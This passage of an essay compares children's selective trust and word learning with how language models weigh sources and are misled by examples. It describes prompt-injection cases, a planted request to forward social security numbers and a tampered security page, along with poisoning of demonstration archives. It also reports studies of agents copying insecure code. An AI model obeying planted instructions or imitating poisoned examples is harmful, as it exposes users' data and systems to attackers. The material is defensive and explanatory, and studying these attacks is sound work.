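Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the experimenter asked afterwards which woman had been right about the familiar animals, 35 of the 48 children knew, and the effect of age remained when the researchers left out those who didn't. Some of the younger children apparently knew who had been wrong and still didn't use this to decide whom to believe. But the two halves had only 24 children each, and the answers themselves affected children's choices more than the women's record did. The researchers had prepared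 two sets of answers, and children found one more believable whoever gave it.

Adults can also give too much weight to confidence. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two mock witnesses, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness, whose confidence had matched her accuracy. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who was always confident, and so did adults who had to do another task at the same time.

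A stranger often has no track record. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) reports a study in which 225 children aged four to eleven chose between two such speakers. One said things that had to be true but were useless, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might have been false. Even the four-year-olds preferred the second speaker, though the children switched to the first when the second speaker's claims were clearly wrong. This preference makes sense when most people are honest, but a liar can easily offer plenty of information.

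In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, strangers gave children aged three to six accurate or inaccurate information and tried to get the children to leave with them. Most five- and six-year-olds refused when the information was inaccurate, and accuracy had less effect on the younger children. Checking what a stranger says protects children well against one who gets details wrong, but not against one who has learned the right details beforehand.

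### What a helpful teacher leaves out

A teacher can also mislead without saying anything false. In 2011, Bonawitz and colleagues studied how children played with an unfamiliar toy that had several hidden functions. *Accessing the Inaccessible* explains that, before playing, some children watched an adult who knew the toy demonstrate part of what it did, while others saw an adult who didn't know the toy set off a hidden function, apparently by accident. According to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, children who had a demonstration from a teacher kept almost entirely to the function they had seen, while children without one were more likely to explore and find others.

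The taught children had a good reason to stop looking. If the toy squeaked, lit up and played music, a helpful adult who knew this would probably have shown them all three. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or several, and that a helpful teacher would show only one of several functions one time in ten. After being shown one function, the child should put the odds at 10 to 1 that the toy does nothing else. An accidental squeak would leave the odds about even, because the adult wasn't choosing what to show.

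Teaching doesn't always have this effect. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites evidence that a teacher's open-ended questions can pass on knowledge without discouraging children from exploring. Wording also matters. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research by Clegg and Legare in which children copied unnecessary steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

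A dishonest teacher can exploit a child's assumption that she is being helpful. If she doesn't want the child to find the music, she can demonstrate only the squeak. The same trick works with words, because the size principle depends on the assumption that a speaker chose her examples to illustrate the word. If "fep" means "dog", a dishonest speaker could make it seem to mean "Dalmatian" by showing three Dalmatians.

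A learner can allow for this. Let *s* be the probability she gives, in advance, to the teacher showing Dalmatians whatever the word means. In the earlier calculation, there were 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals. After three Dalmatians, the probability of each meaning is now

p(*h* | *X*) ∝ p(*h*) × [(1 − *s*) / size(*h*)³ + *s* / 10³].

The first term in the brackets is for an honest teacher, who picks examples from everything the word covers, and the second is for a misleading teacher, who always picks from the 10 Dalmatians. The results below use the same priors as before.

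| Suspicion before the examples | Probability that "fep" means "Dalmatian" | Suspicion after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 34.3% | 68.6% |

Even a little suspicion of the teacher makes a big difference to what a learner should conclude. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if an honest teacher meant "dog", so they are evidence both that the word is narrow and that the teacher is misleading. A learner who began by thinking there was a 10 per cent chance that the teacher was dishonest should end up thinking the teacher probably is, though the teacher has said nothing the learner knows to be false.

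*Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* presents a more general model of this kind, based on work by Shafto and colleagues, in which a learner works out what a word means and how reliable the source is at the same time. The model reproduced the results of two earlier experiments on infants. Fitting existing results is fairly weak evidence that infants reason this way, but the model shows how a learner could come to doubt a new word after the source makes a few mistakes about familiar objects.

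### Ranking text by its source

A language model with fixed weights can't learn who has been reliable from one conversation to the next. Developers have therefore trained models to consider where text comes from. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over instructions in text from tools.

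OpenAI adopted a similar order in its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes its rule that models must treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), sets out the order in more detail.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who or what this would be for the shop |
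|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or type of user | OpenAI |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | The shop owner |
| User | Whoever is using it | A member of staff |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can change, such as style | OpenAI |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | A customer's email |

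Text with the least authority can still be useful. A customer's email contains the facts the model needs to reply, but an instruction in it to refund everyone should have no authority. A higher-level instruction can give such text authority, as when a user tells the model to follow the steps on a web page.

The model's earlier messages have no authority, partly because the model may not have written them. Developers can put any text into the conversation as an "assistant" message, and many do this to provide demonstrations. OpenAI also tells its models not to let their earlier messages influence how they interpret higher-level principles, so a bad reply early in a conversation shouldn't become a reason for more bad replies.

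The source of a piece of text isn't always clear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The line is inside the user's own message and has no quotation marks around it, so it would have the user's authority if position alone decided that. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and not act on it unless the user confirms it.

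In another example, an attacker has altered a company's internal website, and a user asks the model to follow the new security procedures posted there. Some of the steps would turn off security protections. Because the user chose the source, the ranking alone wouldn't stop the model from following them. The model has to notice that no sensible IT department would ask for this, much as a child might notice that whales don't live in the ground.

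OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged", though manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The same objection applies to the article with the hidden request, from the October 2025 version, since hardly anyone would think the user wanted that request carried out.

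Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly gives Claude factors and priorities to weigh, in the hope that Claude can work out sensible rules for itself. It names three "principals" whose requests Claude should help with: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. A web page or a customer's attachment is not a principal, so Claude should treat an instruction in it as information to take into account, not as an order.

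These documents describe what the companies want. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the new version describes.

### Planted instructions and poisoned examples

The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will process for somebody else. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that it is hard to prevent because the software joins text from all sources into a single sequence before the model processes it. The software can mark where each part begins and ends, but the model uses those marks only to the extent that it has been trained to. The model therefore has to tell sources apart within one long text, whereas a child can see and hear that a stranger is not her teacher.

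A poisoned set of examples is different because it needn't contain any instructions. Someone adds or alters examples so that the model picks up the wrong convention. Many applications search an archive for past replies that resemble the new request and put them in the prompt as demonstrations. If an outsider gets false replies into that archive, the application will show them to the model as the convention to follow.

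Ranking by source offers less protection here. The planted line in the article asked for something the user clearly hadn't requested, but the false replies would be where the owner had told the model to look for guidance. Bad advice also influenced Gemini most when it appeared in demonstrations. A system message calling such text untrusted stopped this, but the owner can't call her own examples untrusted and expect the model to copy them.

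Attackers can also use a long run of bad examples, hoping the model will eventually continue the pattern. The effect depends on the model, since more examples made Llama more likely to adopt a bad persona but made Gemini refuse more often. Other software has a fair chance of detecting such a run because it takes up a lot of space and looks unusual, but a couple of false replies among twenty real ones would be harder to detect.

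### How well current models resist

Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In June 2025, Willison wrote that there was "a very good chance" that a model summarising a web page would obey an instruction hidden in it. By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models were doing so well on common tests of resistance that the tests were no longer very useful, as OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains. The company therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks so it could fix weaknesses before releasing its models more widely.

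Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI's report in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones, which arrive through outside content such as web pages. If these scores are the proportion of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones.

A success rate of 2.87 per cent is low for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.87 per cent chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a similar one. But a real attacker can learn from failures and change approach. A fixed test doesn't allow for this, which is a good reason to use an automated attacker like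 GPT-Red.

These scores are for planted instructions, so they don't show whether a model would notice that two of the shop's twenty past replies were false. A model could do very well on such tests and still copy both false replies.

### Should models learn whom to trust?

Children learn to trust some people more than others, and models have some of what they would need to do the same. Training gives a model a great deal of general knowledge, so it could detect when a document gets familiar facts wrong and rely less on the rest. Software could also save notes about which websites or suppliers had been reliable and supply them to the model in later conversations.

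But a track record is useful only if the learner can tell which source it belongs to. A child who has learned that her aunt names animals correctly can recognise her aunt tomorrow, but a model usually has only text to go on, so an attacker can exploit a trusted source's reputation by copying its name, layout and tone. Labels also easily sway models. GPT-5.5 accepted a wrong answer far more often when it appeared under the heading "instruction" than under "example". This resembles the four-year-olds' tendency to trust confident speakers, though writing a heading is even easier than acting confident.

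Software can solve part of this problem. In OpenAI's system, the application assigns each message its role, and the model can't change it. An email can contain text that looks like a message from the developer, but it still arrives as an email. The attacker can't fake the role because it is set outside the text, but this only helps if the model gives more weight to the role than to the imitation.

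Even a genuine track record can mislead if the source is dishonest. If someone has made 20 statements and all were correct, a simple estimate of the chance that the next will be correct is (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95 per cent. This assumes that the next statement is produced in the same way as the others, but a liar may tell 20 small truths to make one big lie more believable. In the standard experiments on children, the unreliable speaker is wrong from the start and doesn't try to earn trust first, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well children would cope with a liar who does.

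A source can also be reliable about facts without having the authority to decide something. If a customer has described every faulty product accurately for ten years, a shop has good reason to believe her when she reports a cracked mug, but she has no right to set its refund policy. Selective trust helps a model judge which claims to believe, and the ranking of sources helps it judge who has the authority to decide, so it needs both. The children who may have remembered an unreliable speaker's word without adopting it did something similar, as did Gemini when it found a code in untrusted text without continuing the harmful advice.

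### The cost of distrust

A model that ignored every example that might be false would be the safest, but it would be useless to the shop. It couldn't learn from past replies to write two friendly lines, because most house styles exist only in what people have already written. It would also ignore a programming team's file of naming conventions. Similarly, a child who refused to learn words from anyone without a proven record couldn't start learning, because she needs to know some words before she can judge whether anyone is using them correctly.

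OpenAI's new Model Spec relies on context even more for matters of style. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that its models can adapt to people's preferences, and has added guidance on inferring those preferences from conversations and memories. Mowshowitz notes that the guidance also advises against generalising too much from context or letting it override the details of a request.

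How much to distrust an example depends on what it could change. Suppose that copying the shop's style makes a reply worth 10p more, while a false example that leads to an undeserved refund costs £40. Following examples about refunds would then lose money on average if more than about one in 400 were false. If a false example could only spoil a reply's tone, at a cost of £1, the owner could tolerate up to one false example in eleven.

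The owner can also limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out, because an attacker who can plant instructions can steal the data. The shop's model has to read customers' order histories and emails, but it doesn't need to send anything. If it only writes drafts, and a member of staff checks each one before sending it or paying a refund, a false example can still produce a bad draft, but the shop won't lose money unless the staff member is fooled too.

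## Mistaken examples and how they are corrected

Most bad examples get into a prompt by accident. Suppose nobody has tampered with the shop's two replies, and the model still refunds the customer who no longer likes a four-month-old lamp. At least three accidents could cause this.

The example may be wrong. Perhaps the shop refunds only the postage when a parcel is late, and the employee who refunded the whole order had forgotten this. A model that copies the reply will copy the mistake too.

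The examples may be right but unrepresentative. Both customers were entitled to their money, but the shop turns down nine complaints in ten, and the owner copied two of the exceptions. Two replies picked at random would both grant refunds only one time in a hundred, so she probably chose ones that ended well.

Or the examples may be fine, but the learner picks the wrong feature. The owner wanted to show length and tone, but the model treated the refund as part of the pattern. The children who decided that "chromium" was another word for green made the same kind of mistake.

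The bad draft looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Adding more replies at random would soon correct an unrepresentative pair. It wouldn't help if staff regularly made the same mistake about late parcels, because the new examples would contain it too. When the model has picked the wrong feature, more examples help only if some of them lack it.

### Keeping one guess or many

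Children often guess a word's meaning wrong and have to correct the mistake. Psychologists disagree about what information a child can still use after a wrong guess.

Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 55 infants aged about 12 or 14 months. Each infant saw 30 slides in less than four minutes. With each slide, the infant saw two unfamiliar shapes and heard two made-up words, such as "bosa" and "manu", with nothing to show which word went with which shape. But each of the six words came with its own shape all ten times the infant heard it, while the other shape on the slide varied.

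The infants then heard one word at a time while looking at two shapes. On average, 46 of the 55 looked longer at the right shape, and each age group reliably preferred the right shape for four of the six words. Smith and Yu concluded that infants can combine evidence from many ambiguous scenes, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. A child who keeps track of several possible pairings at once can recover easily from a wrong guess, because she has also been gathering evidence for the right one. Smith and Yu acknowledged, however, that their results couldn't show whether infants do this or test one hypothesis after another.

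*Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) argues that a learner makes one guess about a word's meaning, remembers only that guess, and checks it the next time she hears the word. If the guess fails, she starts again from nothing.

They tested this on university students, who heard 12 made-up words five times each and clicked on a picture every time. The right object was always among the pictures, and the students got no feedback. In the first experiment, each trial had five pictures. In the second, one of a word's five trials had only two pictures, which left a single alternative to remember. In the third, several trials in a row had two pictures. The table shows how often students were right, depending on their previous guess for the same word.

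| Experiment | Students | After a right guess | After a wrong guess | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pictures each time | 15 | just under 50% | about 20% | 20% |
| Two pictures, then five | 29 | just under 50% | about 20% | 20% |
| Two pictures, then two | 63 | 78% to 93% | slightly above 50% | 50% |

A student who had clicked on a door for "zud" showed no sign of remembering that a bear had also been shown, even when those had been the only two pictures. Eye movements in the first two experiments showed no sign of such memory either, as students who had guessed wrong looked at the right object no more than at another picture.

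Earlier experiments had mostly tested people only at the end, and a final score can't show whether they learned each word gradually or in a single step. Averaged over many words, a learner who guesses at random among five pictures until she is right, and then never forgets, will be right 20, 36, 49, 59 and 67 per cent of the time over five trials. This looks like a gradual build-up of evidence, although she learns each word in a single step.

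Trueswell and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Medina and colleagues in which adults watched muted videos of parents talking to toddlers and guessed a missing word. People who guessed wrong on one clip were right 11 per cent of the time on the next, compared with 9 per cent for people who had seen no earlier clip.

These results are strong evidence about adults, but they don't overturn the infant study. The infants saw each pairing ten times within minutes, while the students had 11 other words between one "zud" and the next. In the third experiment, students who had guessed wrong were also slightly above chance on two of four comparisons. Trueswell and colleagues consider this effect fragile and possibly spurious, but a faint memory of the alternatives would produce the same pattern.

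Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, propose such a compromise. They argue that learners remember their favoured guess well and the alternatives less well, with limits on attention and memory determining how much of the alternatives they retain. This explains why infants learning six words could seem to track every possible meaning, while students learning twelve could seem to track only one guess. It also means that how well learners recover from a mistake depends on how much else they had to remember at the time.

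A word's meaning is much easier to work out in a laboratory scene than at home. Gleitman and Trueswell (2020), in *Easy Words*, report that when adults watched muted clips of ordinary family life, most of them could guess the parent's word in only 7 per cent of the clips. They call these rare clear clips "gems" and argue that early learning depends on such moments.

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, tested whether evidence from such messy scenes can accumulate. Using 2,441 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 48 children, they trained models to match what people said with what the camera showed. The best model picked the right photograph out of four for 81.6 per cent of 60 common objects, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

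This result can support both sides. Accumulating evidence across scenes clearly works on real experience. But by an automatic rating, only about 10 per cent of the utterances referred to something visible. A model trained on these alone scored 88.8 per cent, and the rest of the data added nothing to its score.

The study shows that the information is there, but it doesn't show that children extract it in the same way. The best model started with a visual system trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and models with visual systems trained only on the children's videos did far worse. Adding images also didn't give the models the acceleration that Frank found in children.

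### Errors that stay in the context

Mistakes stay in a language model's prompt along with everything else, including mistakes that the model made itself.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that requires only care. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn wrong.

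If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability *p*, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

A model with a constant 99 per cent accuracy per step would have about a 50 per cent chance of making a mistake within 69 steps. In this test, however, accuracy fell as the task went on, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

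To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and contrast it with people, who usually get better at a task with practice.

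Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training had rewarded these models for correct results rather than likely continuations, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, while asking them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

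But reasoning doesn't protect a model from every kind of error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to verify it, and asked them to solve the problem themselves. The averages below weight four sets of difficult competition mathematics problems equally.

| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
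|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one attempt into another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models produced attempts that were closer to it than the attempts they made without a draft. This happened even when the models were explicitly told that the draft was wrong.

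The results for Qwen3 seem to contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, but the two tests left different kinds of mistakes in the context. The running-total test left only wrong numbers, which didn't help the model look up the next number. A wrong solution to the same problem gives the model a complete line of reasoning to follow, and the model can reject the answer and still reuse the first steps. For the shop, a bad reply to a similar complaint is therefore probably more harmful than one about something else.

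Agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often have a record of their own failures. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely a small model was to repeat an incorrect tool use after receiving an error message. Among four possible next actions, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Having the text of the failed action in the context accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, whatever the error message said about it. Telling the model not to repeat the action didn't help. Replacing the text of the action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

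Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst remedy for repetition, because it put the model back in the same situation that had produced the mistake. All six models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion weights, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems that companies sell in late 2026. But the same reasoning applies to a shop owner who deletes a bad draft and regenerates it without changing the prompt.

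Stronger agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs that contained errors. Agents finished the task in 60.0 per cent of runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6 per cent where they recovered from none. After recovering once, they also recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 per cent of errors of a different type. An error followed by its correction may serve as an example of how to fix that type of error, or some types may be consistently easier to fix.

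### Flawed code as an example

The clearest evidence on recent systems comes from programming, where an agent usually has thousands of lines of existing code to imitate. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy security flaws from that code.

In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications in folders that already held unrelated applications. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no existing applications, and secure ones raised it. The other experiment used five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a security flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included a safety check, such as checking that data fits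 in the space reserved for it, or lacked one. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure.

All the agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the examples were insecure. The researchers tested those two only on the real projects. Warning the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, and telling them to follow the existing style increased it. Flaws unrelated to the new task made little difference.

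These agents generally had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their insecure code, they identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5 per cent. An agent may therefore copy a bad example that it would recognise as bad if asked. This may be partly because programmers normally want new code to match the code around it.

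### How partners settle on a name

People in conversation have a better way of catching mistakes, because each can check whether the other has understood. In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied this with pairs of students who couldn't see each other. Both students had the same 12 abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One described the figures in order so that the other could arrange them to match, and they did this six times.

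The first speaker proposed a description, and the partner accepted it, asked about it or offered a better one. They moved on only once both seemed satisfied. The speaker used about 41 words for each figure at first, but only about eight by the sixth round. For example, the speaker first described one figure at length as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and eventually called it "the ice skater".

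Susan Brennan and Clark showed in 1996 that such names are partly specific to the pair of speakers. Someone who has used "pennyloafer" to distinguish one shoe from several others tends to keep using it with the same partner, even when only one shoe is left and "shoe" would do. With a new partner, the speaker is more likely to return to "shoe". Brennan and Clark called these temporary agreements conceptual pacts.

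A learner must therefore work out whether a surprising usage belongs to one partner or to everybody. In 2023, Robert Hawkins and colleagues described this as inference at two levels. For one partner *k*, it comes to

p(*Θ*, *θ*ₖ | *D*ₖ) ∝ p(*Θ*) × p(*θ*ₖ | *Θ*) × p(*D*ₖ | *θ*ₖ).

Here *Θ* stands for how the community uses words, *θ*ₖ for how this partner uses them, and *D*ₖ for the conversation so far. Each additional partner adds two more terms like the last two. One person's odd name for a figure mostly changes the learner's beliefs about that person. If several people use the name independently, the best explanation is that the whole community uses it.

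This is the problem of the unrepresentative example again. If both of the shop's replies contain a joke, joking could be the house style or one employee's habit. A reader who knew that two different people wrote the replies would have better evidence for a house style, but the prompt doesn't include the names of whoever wrote them.

Models have been much worse than people at forming conventions of this kind. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested image-processing models in a similar game. The models could often follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but didn't shorten their own. Even with very explicit instructions, only some models, such as GPT-4, did so.

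In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) repeated the test with words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and each object came up six times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller models didn't form conventions, and their messages often became longer.

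Hua and colleagues then further trained the two smaller models to prefer shorter wording for later mentions, using examples from 2,000 television scripts in which a character first refers to something at length and later more briefly. After this training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26 per cent between the first and last rounds of the game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's shrank by 14 per cent. Both models' descriptions also became more consistent, and the listener identified more of the objects.

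People's descriptions ended up 17.3 characters long. This excludes about a third of the human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they misunderstood the instructions. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes related training for models that process images, so the skill seems to be teachable. Hua and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

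These tests measured only whether names became shorter and more stable. The students in 1986 also caught misunderstandings before they became conventions. The shop's prompt has no such step, because the owner proposes a pattern and the model uses it immediately.

### Repairing the refund prompt

The owner should first check that her two examples are correct. If the full refund for the late parcel was a mistake, she should rewrite that reply to show what the shop really does. Marking the reply as wrong would be less reliable, since errors marked as such in the prompt still influenced both Cheng and colleagues' reasoning models and Gumaan's small ones.

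She can then add a different kind of example, such as a short, friendly answer to someone who asked about opening hours. This rules out the four of the seven readings of the original replies in which every reply includes a refund. The experiments with "feps" support this approach, because adults extended the word to other breeds far more often after seeing three different breeds of dog than after seeing three Dalmatians. Sun and colleagues also found that good examples improve an agent's work.

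The model could still conclude that everyone who complains gets a refund. A contrasting example, such as the short, friendly refusal suggested earlier, deals with this. The toddlers' training with "wif" included a similar contrast, though Smith and colleagues didn't measure how much it contributed. The owner should use an example of a good refusal, not a bad refund labelled as a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored harmful answers labelled this way, but the evidence on errors in the context suggests that other models might not.

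Several readings remain. The shop may give refunds when it is at fault, or only in the first month, or only for cheap items. More examples could distinguish between these one by one, but stating the rule does so at once: "Refund items that arrive damaged. Refund only the postage if a parcel is late. Don't refund customers who change their minds after 30 days."

The evidence for rules is good, at least in programming. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between a better and a worse way to write code. They chose the better way in every scored decision when a written standard agreed with the existing code, in 33 per cent when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

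A rule that models follow so closely has to stay up to date. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied a real instruction file that still named an old folder for running tests. Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs, and although they usually fixed the bug anyway, none corrected the file. With the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about a third more steps than with the right one. Deleting the line didn't help it, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. So if the shop starts accepting returns for 60 days, the owner should update the rule rather than delete it.

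No rule covers every case. A customer might write that their lamp worked for four months and then stopped, which is neither damage on arrival nor a change of mind. The owner can tell the model to ask her about such cases before it drafts a reply, for example, "Do we refund items that break after a few months?"

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment is good evidence that, among people, a well-timed question prevents a misunderstanding from spreading. The evidence for models is indirect. Sun and colleagues' agents often identified a flaw once someone asked about it, which suggests that pausing to check the examples could help. But models also tend to guess too early when details arrive over several messages, so the owner can't count on the model to ask when it should. She could use the broken lamp to test whether it does. After answering its question, she should add the answer to the rule so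 that the model doesn't have to ask again.
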